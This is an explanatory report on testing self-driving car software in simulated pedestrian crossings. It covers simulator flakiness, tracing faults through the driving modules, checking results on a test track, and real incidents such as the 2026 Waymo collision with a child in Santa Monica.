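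Collisions with other vehicles varied far more than collisions with pedestrians. This is only mildly reassuring for crossing tests, because the average for pedestrians includes scenarios that did not involve pedestrians. In at least one scenario, the number of pedestrian collisions differed by two or more between runs.

MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, had far fewer flaky scenarios, only 3 in 1,000. But its scenarios contained no pedestrians, and it used different driving software, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

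The figures for CARLA 0.9.15 may not apply to later releases. CARLA's *Release 0.10.0* moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5 and replaced its physics engine, while *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) kept the older line on Unreal Engine 4.26. Testers using either release would need to measure its repeatability themselves.

### How often verdicts flip

Osikowicz and colleagues counted any change in the number of faults. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati instead counted tests that passed in some of ten runs and failed in others. They had already fixed the seeds they could control and used synchronous mode. Their simulated pedestrians only stood on the pavement, so the closest equivalent to a crossing is the rule on keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

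| Driving software | Simulator | Flaky on lane keeping | Flaky on distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in autopilot | CARLA | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Pylot | CARLA | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Transfuser | CARLA | 40% | 4% |
| Built-in driver | BeamNG | 66.9% | 74.4% |

Pylot has separate modules for perceiving, planning and steering, while Transfuser does everything in one neural network. Amini and colleagues suggest that the single network is more sensitive to small differences between images. The table supports this for lane keeping but not for distance from other vehicles. They also ran only 100 tests with Transfuser, against 1,000 for each of the others.

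The team watched videos of 40 flaky tests, each run ten times. Only one test showed something physically impossible: the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. The rest showed erratic control, such as a car spinning on the spot, or ordinary driving that ended differently from run to run. A tester who discarded every flaky test would throw away evidence of possible faults in the driving software. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded its flaky tests, which made up 1% to 5% of the total. This would be a particularly bad idea for crossings, because those whose results change between runs tend to be the ones where the car only narrowly avoids a collision.

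Repeating tests also uncovers more failures, but it is more useful for learning how reliably a known failure occurs than for finding new ones. With Pylot, 1,000 random tests run once each revealed 19 failures to keep a safe distance from other vehicles, and 1,000 tests run ten times each revealed 66. Running 10,000 different tests once each would have taken as many simulations as the repeated tests and, at the same failure rate as the single runs, would have found about 190 failures.

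### Replaying what the planner received

Some of the variation comes from the driving software. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, consists of modules that send each other messages. Its planning module always produces the same plan from the same messages, but the messages arrive at different times from run to run. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran 658 simulated collisions nine times each. Only 471 (71.6%) happened again in every rerun.

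Their program records the messages during a test, works out which ones the planner used for each decision, and feeds them back to the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions. The replay exactly matched 97% of 231,463 plans, whereas rerunning the full simulation matched about 0.5%.

An engineer can replay a recorded crossing to find the car's faulty decision and check that new code no longer makes it. The replay can't show that the car's new plan is safe, because the recorded pedestrian won't react to it. To test that, the engineer has to simulate the whole crossing again several times.

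### The same crossing in two simulators

A failure that recurs on every run may still be specific to one simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A car drove along a straight road, and a pedestrian crossed from the right. In each simulator, a search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point to produce 400 collisions or near misses. Because the system warns the driver but never brakes, the team counted a violation if it failed to detect the pedestrian, not simply if the car hit the pedestrian.

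| Violations found in | Number | Still violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer even near misses, because the car and the pedestrian moved differently. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. In both simulators, the system failed whenever the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

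The team confirmed fewer violations in Pro-SiVIC than in the other simulator, but only a comparison with real crossings could show which of the two is more accurate. The link to Pro-SiVIC lost about 20% of its messages, so the team ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most frequent result, which gives a stable answer but discards rare results.

Distances agreed better between the simulators than time to collision, which depended on each simulator's sensor model. For a Bristol-style test, it therefore makes sense to calculate the precondition zone from the true positions in the simulation, not from the car's sensor readings. Having the pedestrian step out when the car reaches a certain point should also transfer better between simulators than using a fixed start and speed, since the trigger compensates for some of the difference in movement.

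Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator and relying mainly on results that carry over from one to another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) predicts that tests will be less flaky when two simulators agree on them. Failures that appear in both simulators are good ones to investigate first, but the others still matter because a fault may appear only in the simulator that models the relevant sensor well.

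### Running a crossing so that others can repeat it

Testers should start with a fixed time step and synchronous mode, then record every seed, the versions of the simulator and driving software, and the load on the processor and graphics card. A seed recreates the same random choices but doesn't control the order in which threads finish. The 75% load limit comes from one computer, so each team needs to find its own limit by repeating a few crossings at different loads. Chance and colleagues recommend increasing the number of repeats tenfold at a time until the worst deviation stays within the tolerance.

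How many repeats a crossing needs depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. The formula behind the RAND mileage figure also gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |

Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. Ten runs per scenario are a reasonable first check, but they reliably reveal only failures that occur in about a quarter of runs or more.

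Few teams can run every crossing hundreds of times. They could run each one a few times and save further runs for borderline cases, where the pedestrian entered near an edge of the zone or the car stopped within half a metre of them. The result should be a count, such as "3 collisions in 30 runs", because a single pass or fail hides the variation between runs. Even one collision should be investigated if the car could have avoided it.

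Each run should stop at the first impact, after the testbench has logged the impact speed. The result for the pedestrian rule is known by then, and anything later may be unreliable, even for cars that weren't involved. This means these tests can't examine what a car does after a collision. In 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then became trapped under a driverless car operated by Cruise. To test how a car responds to something like that, developers need a simulator whose collisions are also repeatable.

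## What these tests can reveal about defects in the vehicle software

When an avoidable collision recurs reliably, engineers know that the car has a fault, but not where it is. Most driving systems pass information through a chain of modules. Perception finds and labels objects in the sensor data, prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control turns the plan into commands for the brakes and steering. Any one of these modules can cause a collision, and they can also cause one together if each produces the correct output slightly late.

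### Following one failed test through the software

An engineer looks for the first module that received correct input and produced incorrect output. This is easier in a simulator than on a road because the simulator's log also contains the pedestrian's true position at every moment.

| Question | What to compare in the log | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software detect the pedestrian? | Its list of objects and the true positions | A pedestrian in plain view is missing or metres out of place |
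| Did it classify them correctly? | The object's label and its true type | The label is "cyclist" or "post", or keeps changing |
| Did it predict that they would cross? | The predicted path and the path they walked | The predicted path stays on the pavement |
| Did it plan to stop? | The planned speed and the predicted path | The car plans to drive through a spot where it expects the pedestrian to be |
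| Did it send the command? | The braking command and the plan | The command is weaker or later than planned |
| Did the car slow down? | The actual deceleration and the command | The car brakes less than the software requested |

The order of the questions matters because if perception missed the pedestrian, the prediction and the plan will look wrong too. An engineer who started at the bottom of the table might rewrite a planner that works. A fault in the last row may be in the simulator's model of the brakes rather than in the car.

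Each entry also needs a time. If a pedestrian appears 14 metres ahead of the Bristol car, which drives at 9 metres per second and needs 6 metres to brake to a halt, the brakes have to come on within 8 metres, or 0.89 seconds. Here is an invented log of such a crossing:

| Time since the pedestrian appeared | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Perception detects an object |
| 0.4 s | Perception labels it a pedestrian |
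| 0.7 s | Prediction expects the pedestrian to cross |
| 0.8 s | Planning decides to stop |
| 1.0 s | The brakes come on |

The car has 5 metres left when it starts braking, and it hits the pedestrian at 3.7 metres per second. Every module's output was correct, but saving 0.12 seconds at any step would have prevented the collision. Prediction is the longest step, at 0.3 seconds, so it is the obvious one to shorten first. But a module that needs less evidence before it predicts that someone will cross will also make that prediction more often for people who stay on the pavement.

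If the log leaves the cause unclear, the engineer can replace one module's output with the true values from the simulator and run the crossing again. If the collision disappears when the planner receives the pedestrian's true positions, perception was probably at fault. This test takes several runs because results can vary even when nothing is changed. A driving system that consists of a single neural network may have no list of objects or predicted paths to inspect. The engineer can only change the input, for example by moving the same crossing from night to day, and see which changes make the car brake in time.

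### When the simulator supplies perfect positions

Some testbenches skip sensor simulation and send the true position of every road user straight to the later modules. This saves computing time, but testers cannot use them to answer the first two questions in the table.

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, used this set-up to test version 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo. The car drove towards its destination while a pedestrian crossed from the right. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-scoring tests and changes them slightly, varied the pedestrian's route, speed and colour, the weather and the time of day. It tried to make this score as low as possible:

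score = (distance between the car and other road users, added up over time) − (length of the car's journey) − 1,000 × (number of collisions)

With a budget of 200 simulations, the search caused twice as many collisions as random testing did. Many of the collisions did not happen again when the team reran the same test, which the team attributed mainly to Apollo. The safety rule also didn't account for whether the car could still have avoided the pedestrian, so some of the collisions may not indicate faults.

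Apollo received the pedestrian's exact position, so the experiment could not test pedestrian detection, despite the paper's title. Poor visibility therefore cannot explain the published collision on a rainy night. The claim that the search found more varied failures has a similar problem, because Ebadi and colleagues measured variety across all the settings, including colour and weather. Two collisions on the same path would count as different if one involved a red pedestrian at noon and the other a blue pedestrian at dusk, although the planner received much the same information in both.

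A crossing test that gives the software the pedestrian's exact position can reveal faults in prediction, planning and control. Only a test that includes the sensors can reveal whether the software loses track of a pedestrian or mislabels them. The pedestrian's appearance, the lighting and anything the pedestrian is carrying or pushing also matter in that kind of test. Tests that supply exact positions are therefore of limited use for understanding fatal crashes like the one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

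Running each crossing twice, once with simulated sensors and once bypassing perception, would help locate defects. A collision that happens only with simulated sensors suggests a defect in perception, and one that happens in both runs suggests a defect in a later module.

### Taking simulated failures to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether a real car would fail the same crossings as a simulated one. They built a virtual copy of a test track in Concord, California, and ran the driving software Apollo 3.5 first in the simulator and then in a Lincoln on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The car turned right at a junction while the pedestrian walked into the road, paused and walked on. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused.

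The rule was that the centre of the car must stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The simulated car broke it in 2% of 1,294 tests. The team chose seven tests to repeat on the track:

| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

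Simulation separated the dangerous crossings from the harmless ones fairly well, although the five unsafe runs, out of eight, came from only two tests. One of the five was a collision. The other four were not all close calls, because the safety rule uses the distance from the car's centre, so a pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the car's side still breaks it.

Simulation helped mainly by showing the team where to look for failures. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. With a 2% failure rate, 23 randomly chosen tests would have produced about half a failure on average.

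Individual runs matched the simulation much less well. In one of the borderline tests, the car came within 3.4 metres of the dummy in one run and no closer than 14.4 metres in another. This may be partly because the dummy's platform could not start automatically when the car reached a set distance. Somebody started it by hand when a countdown ended, which added human reaction time to the fixed script. When the team put the timings from some of the track runs back into the simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one had, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

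### What caused the failures on the track

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings and suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe runs. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car braked at first, then inched forward while the dummy stood in the road, and hit it. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, the planner switched back and forth between giving way and going first. A pedestrian who keeps walking, as the Bristol pedestrians do, might never have exposed this switching.

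Both tests that were unsafe in simulation failed for more than one reason. The first failed because of the missed detection in one run and the indecisive planner in the next. The second failed once because of the wrong prediction and twice because of the indecisive planner. An engineer who traced and fixed only the first failure of each test would have seen the test fail again and might have concluded that the fix hadn't worked. So it is worth tracing every failed run separately, even when the crossing is the same.

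Four planning faults in six runs are too few to show where driving software usually fails. In *SCENORITA*, Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that found more bugs in planning than in any other module of open-source driving systems. Their program tests only planning, as Warner and colleagues did with their truck in 2026, and such tests can't find faults in perception.

Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019 and was the newest version that the team's hardware could run, so its particular faults are weak evidence about current software. Crossings still cause trouble in more recent tests. In the closed-road experiment of 2025, a car usually reacted too late, but a count of late reactions doesn't identify which module was late.

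### Why activating a rule is not the same as finding a fault

The 2019 Bristol experiment measured how often pedestrians activated the collision rule, and its car could neither pass nor fail. The closest controlled evidence on whether software agents find faults comes from *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), in which a robot handed table legs to a simulated person. The team generated 160 tests with each of three methods: random choice, model checking, and belief-desire-intention agents, the approach used for the Bristol pedestrians. Each cell of the table gives the number of tests that activated the requirement, followed by how many of those the robot failed.

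| Requirement | Random | Model checking | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide in time whether to let go of the leg | 23 / 4 | 87 / 50 | 61 / 16 |
| Let go if the person is ready | 3 / 0 | 45 / 10 | 36 / 5 |
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | 24 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 65 / 2 |
| Once activated, always release or discard the leg | 57 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 72 / 0 |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 64 / 31 | 130 / 2 | 83 / 4 |
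| Keep the joints below a set speed | 160 / 0 | 160 / 0 | 160 / 0 |

Model checking activated the rule about closing the hand twice as often as random testing, but it found 2 failures while random testing found 31. Ranking the methods by activations would therefore have reversed their order by failures found. Random testing may have found more because the simulated person acted at odd moments, while the other methods mostly led the person through an orderly handover.

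Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the agents were best at finding violations, because only they broke the rule about keeping hold of the leg. That conclusion depends on two failed tests. If agents and model checking were equally likely to break the rule each time they activated it, both failures would still come from the agents about one time in six. The agents also found the fewest failures overall, 27 compared with 35 for random testing and 62 for model checking.

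One fault can break several requirements. The robot broke the first three because it sometimes failed to decide in time. The table may therefore contain only two faults, the slow decision and the closing hand, and random testing found both. In a second experiment, a robot worked in a flat with a small dog. A robot that ran into the dog fell over and could not finish its task, so one collision could break several requirements. All three methods found violations of all four requirements in this experiment.

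The agents in the robot study produced their tests before the simulation began, but the Bristol pedestrians react to the car during the run. The robot study therefore can't show whether reacting helps to find faults.

On the Bristol street, a test can activate the rule without exposing a fault. If a software update delayed the brakes by 0.3 seconds, a car that used to stop in 12 metres would need 14.7, so it would hit anyone who entered its path between 12 and 14.7 metres ahead and stayed there. The precondition zone runs from 12 to 21 metres. If pedestrians' entry points were spread evenly across it, 30% of the valid tests would expose the fault. If all the pedestrians entered at 18 metres or more, no test would expose the fault, even though every test would activate the rule.

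Testers could directly measure how well each kind of simulated pedestrian reveals defects by planting known faults in a working driving system and counting how many each kind exposes. The faults could include late braking, a one-second gap in detection, or a planner that ignores people on the pavement.

### What a failure and a pass prove

A checker that reports only pass or fail merges outcomes that mean different things. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, keep them apart by asking two questions about each run: whether the planned situation occurred, and whether the car obeyed the rule. They developed the scheme for spacecraft and robots and applied it to motorway driving in CARLA, but it suits a crossing just as well:

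| | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| The planned crossing happened | A valid pass | A valid failure, to report |
| The planned crossing did not happen | Good behaviour in an unplanned situation; the scenario may need correcting | A failure in an unplanned situation; the scenario may need correcting |

The collision in the bottom row counts as a pass under the if-then assertion. This scheme still shows the collision, so someone can check whether the pedestrian stepped out too late for the car to stop.

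A single valid failure proves that this version of the software can hit a pedestrian in this simulator when the rule requires it to avoid the collision. Passing any number of tests can't prove that the software will always avoid such collisions. But a failure doesn't identify the faulty module, and the real car may behave differently, as it did in three of the eight track runs that Fremont and colleagues expected to be unsafe.

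A valid pass is evidence about only one crossing, and the car may have passed for the wrong reason. It might have braked for a shadow just before the pedestrian stepped out, or been driving slowly because of a bend. Testers can rule this out if the log shows that the software detected the pedestrian, predicted that they would cross and braked because of that prediction. They could automate this check for every pass, since few people will read a thousand logs of successful tests.

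### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the road near her school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It reported that the girl got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight when she was almost past it. She had minor injuries.

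Waymo said the car detected the child and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. This at least partly answers the first and last questions of the fault table. The reported account doesn't include how long the software took to detect her or to start braking, and without those times nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it was slow.

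Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of the speed would have been only 15² = 225, so the same braking from the same spot would have stopped the car before it reached her. If the impact speed was below 6 mph, the case is slightly stronger. The 2 mph difference matters somewhat because the crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone.

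A Bristol-style test could easily miss this. The Highway Code formula gives a stopping distance of 9.3 metres at 17 mph. If the girl came into view closer than that, the rule would class the collision as unavoidable and the checker would record a vacuous pass. The car might still have avoided the collision if it had slowed down a few seconds earlier for the school and the queue of cars.

Five days after a Waymo car struck a child near a school, the American safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation with the notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and the notice mentions speed limits in particular. To test for caution, a simulation would need parked or queueing cars that hide the pedestrian, plus a separate assertion about the car's speed before anyone appears.

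### Pedestrians who stay on the kerb

A car could easily pass every crossing test by braking hard for anyone near the road, but its passengers and the drivers behind it would soon object.

In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reviewed injury reports that companies had filed with the American workplace safety agency. Test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars had suffered sprains, back pain and whiplash. The contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries for 2025, mostly from hard braking (Mogg, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*). One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that wasn't there. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that there were few injuries relative to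 the millions of miles driven.

*Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (Estrada, 2026) notes that the number of injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles. The software therefore didn't necessarily get worse. The reports also mix several causes. Stopping suddenly for debris that isn't there is a perception fault, but some of the other sudden stops happened because the driving system had shut itself down over an internal problem. A simulated pedestrian wouldn't expose that problem unless the testbench ran the same internal checks.

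Sudden braking can also hurt people behind the car. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Zoox after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them, according to *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking, and NHTSA later closed the case.

A tester can check with very little extra work whether the car brakes needlessly for a pedestrian on the pavement, though none of these accounts mentions one. Neither of the American braking standard's two tests for needless braking involves a pedestrian. Huai and colleagues count hard braking as a violation, along with collisions, speeding, unsafe lane changes and fast acceleration. That is too strict for a crossing test, because an emergency stop is sometimes the right response. The rule against hard braking should apply only when nobody is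 in the car's path or about to enter it.

It is hard to judge whether a pedestrian is "about to enter" the road. The tester knows when a pedestrian is programmed to stop at the kerb, but the driving software can only use the pedestrian's movements to predict this. A careful driver would ease off if someone strode towards the road without slowing, and the test shouldn't fail a car for doing the same. One second of gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared slows the Bristol car from 9 to 7 metres per second and shortens its stopping distance from 12 metres to 8.3. So the kerb rule should allow mild braking and forbid only harsh braking, perhaps with the American standard's limit of 0.25 g.

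The fairest test uses pairs of runs in which the pedestrian walks up to the kerb in the same way at the same moment, then steps out in one run and stops in the other. Until then the two runs should be practically identical, so a car that brakes hard before the pedestrian reaches the kerb will do so in both. A car that stops for everyone passes every run in which the pedestrian steps out and fails every run in which they stop, while a car that ignores pedestrians does the reverse. Pedestrians who chat at the kerb, walk along it or turn back would make useful variations.

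Even a car that rarely brakes for people who stay on the pavement can make more needless emergency stops than necessary ones, because most people at the roadside never step out. If one person in 1,000 steps out and the car brakes hard for 1% of the others, it makes about ten needless emergency stops for every necessary one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one needless stop, a tester needs about 300 tests in which the pedestrian stays on the pavement.
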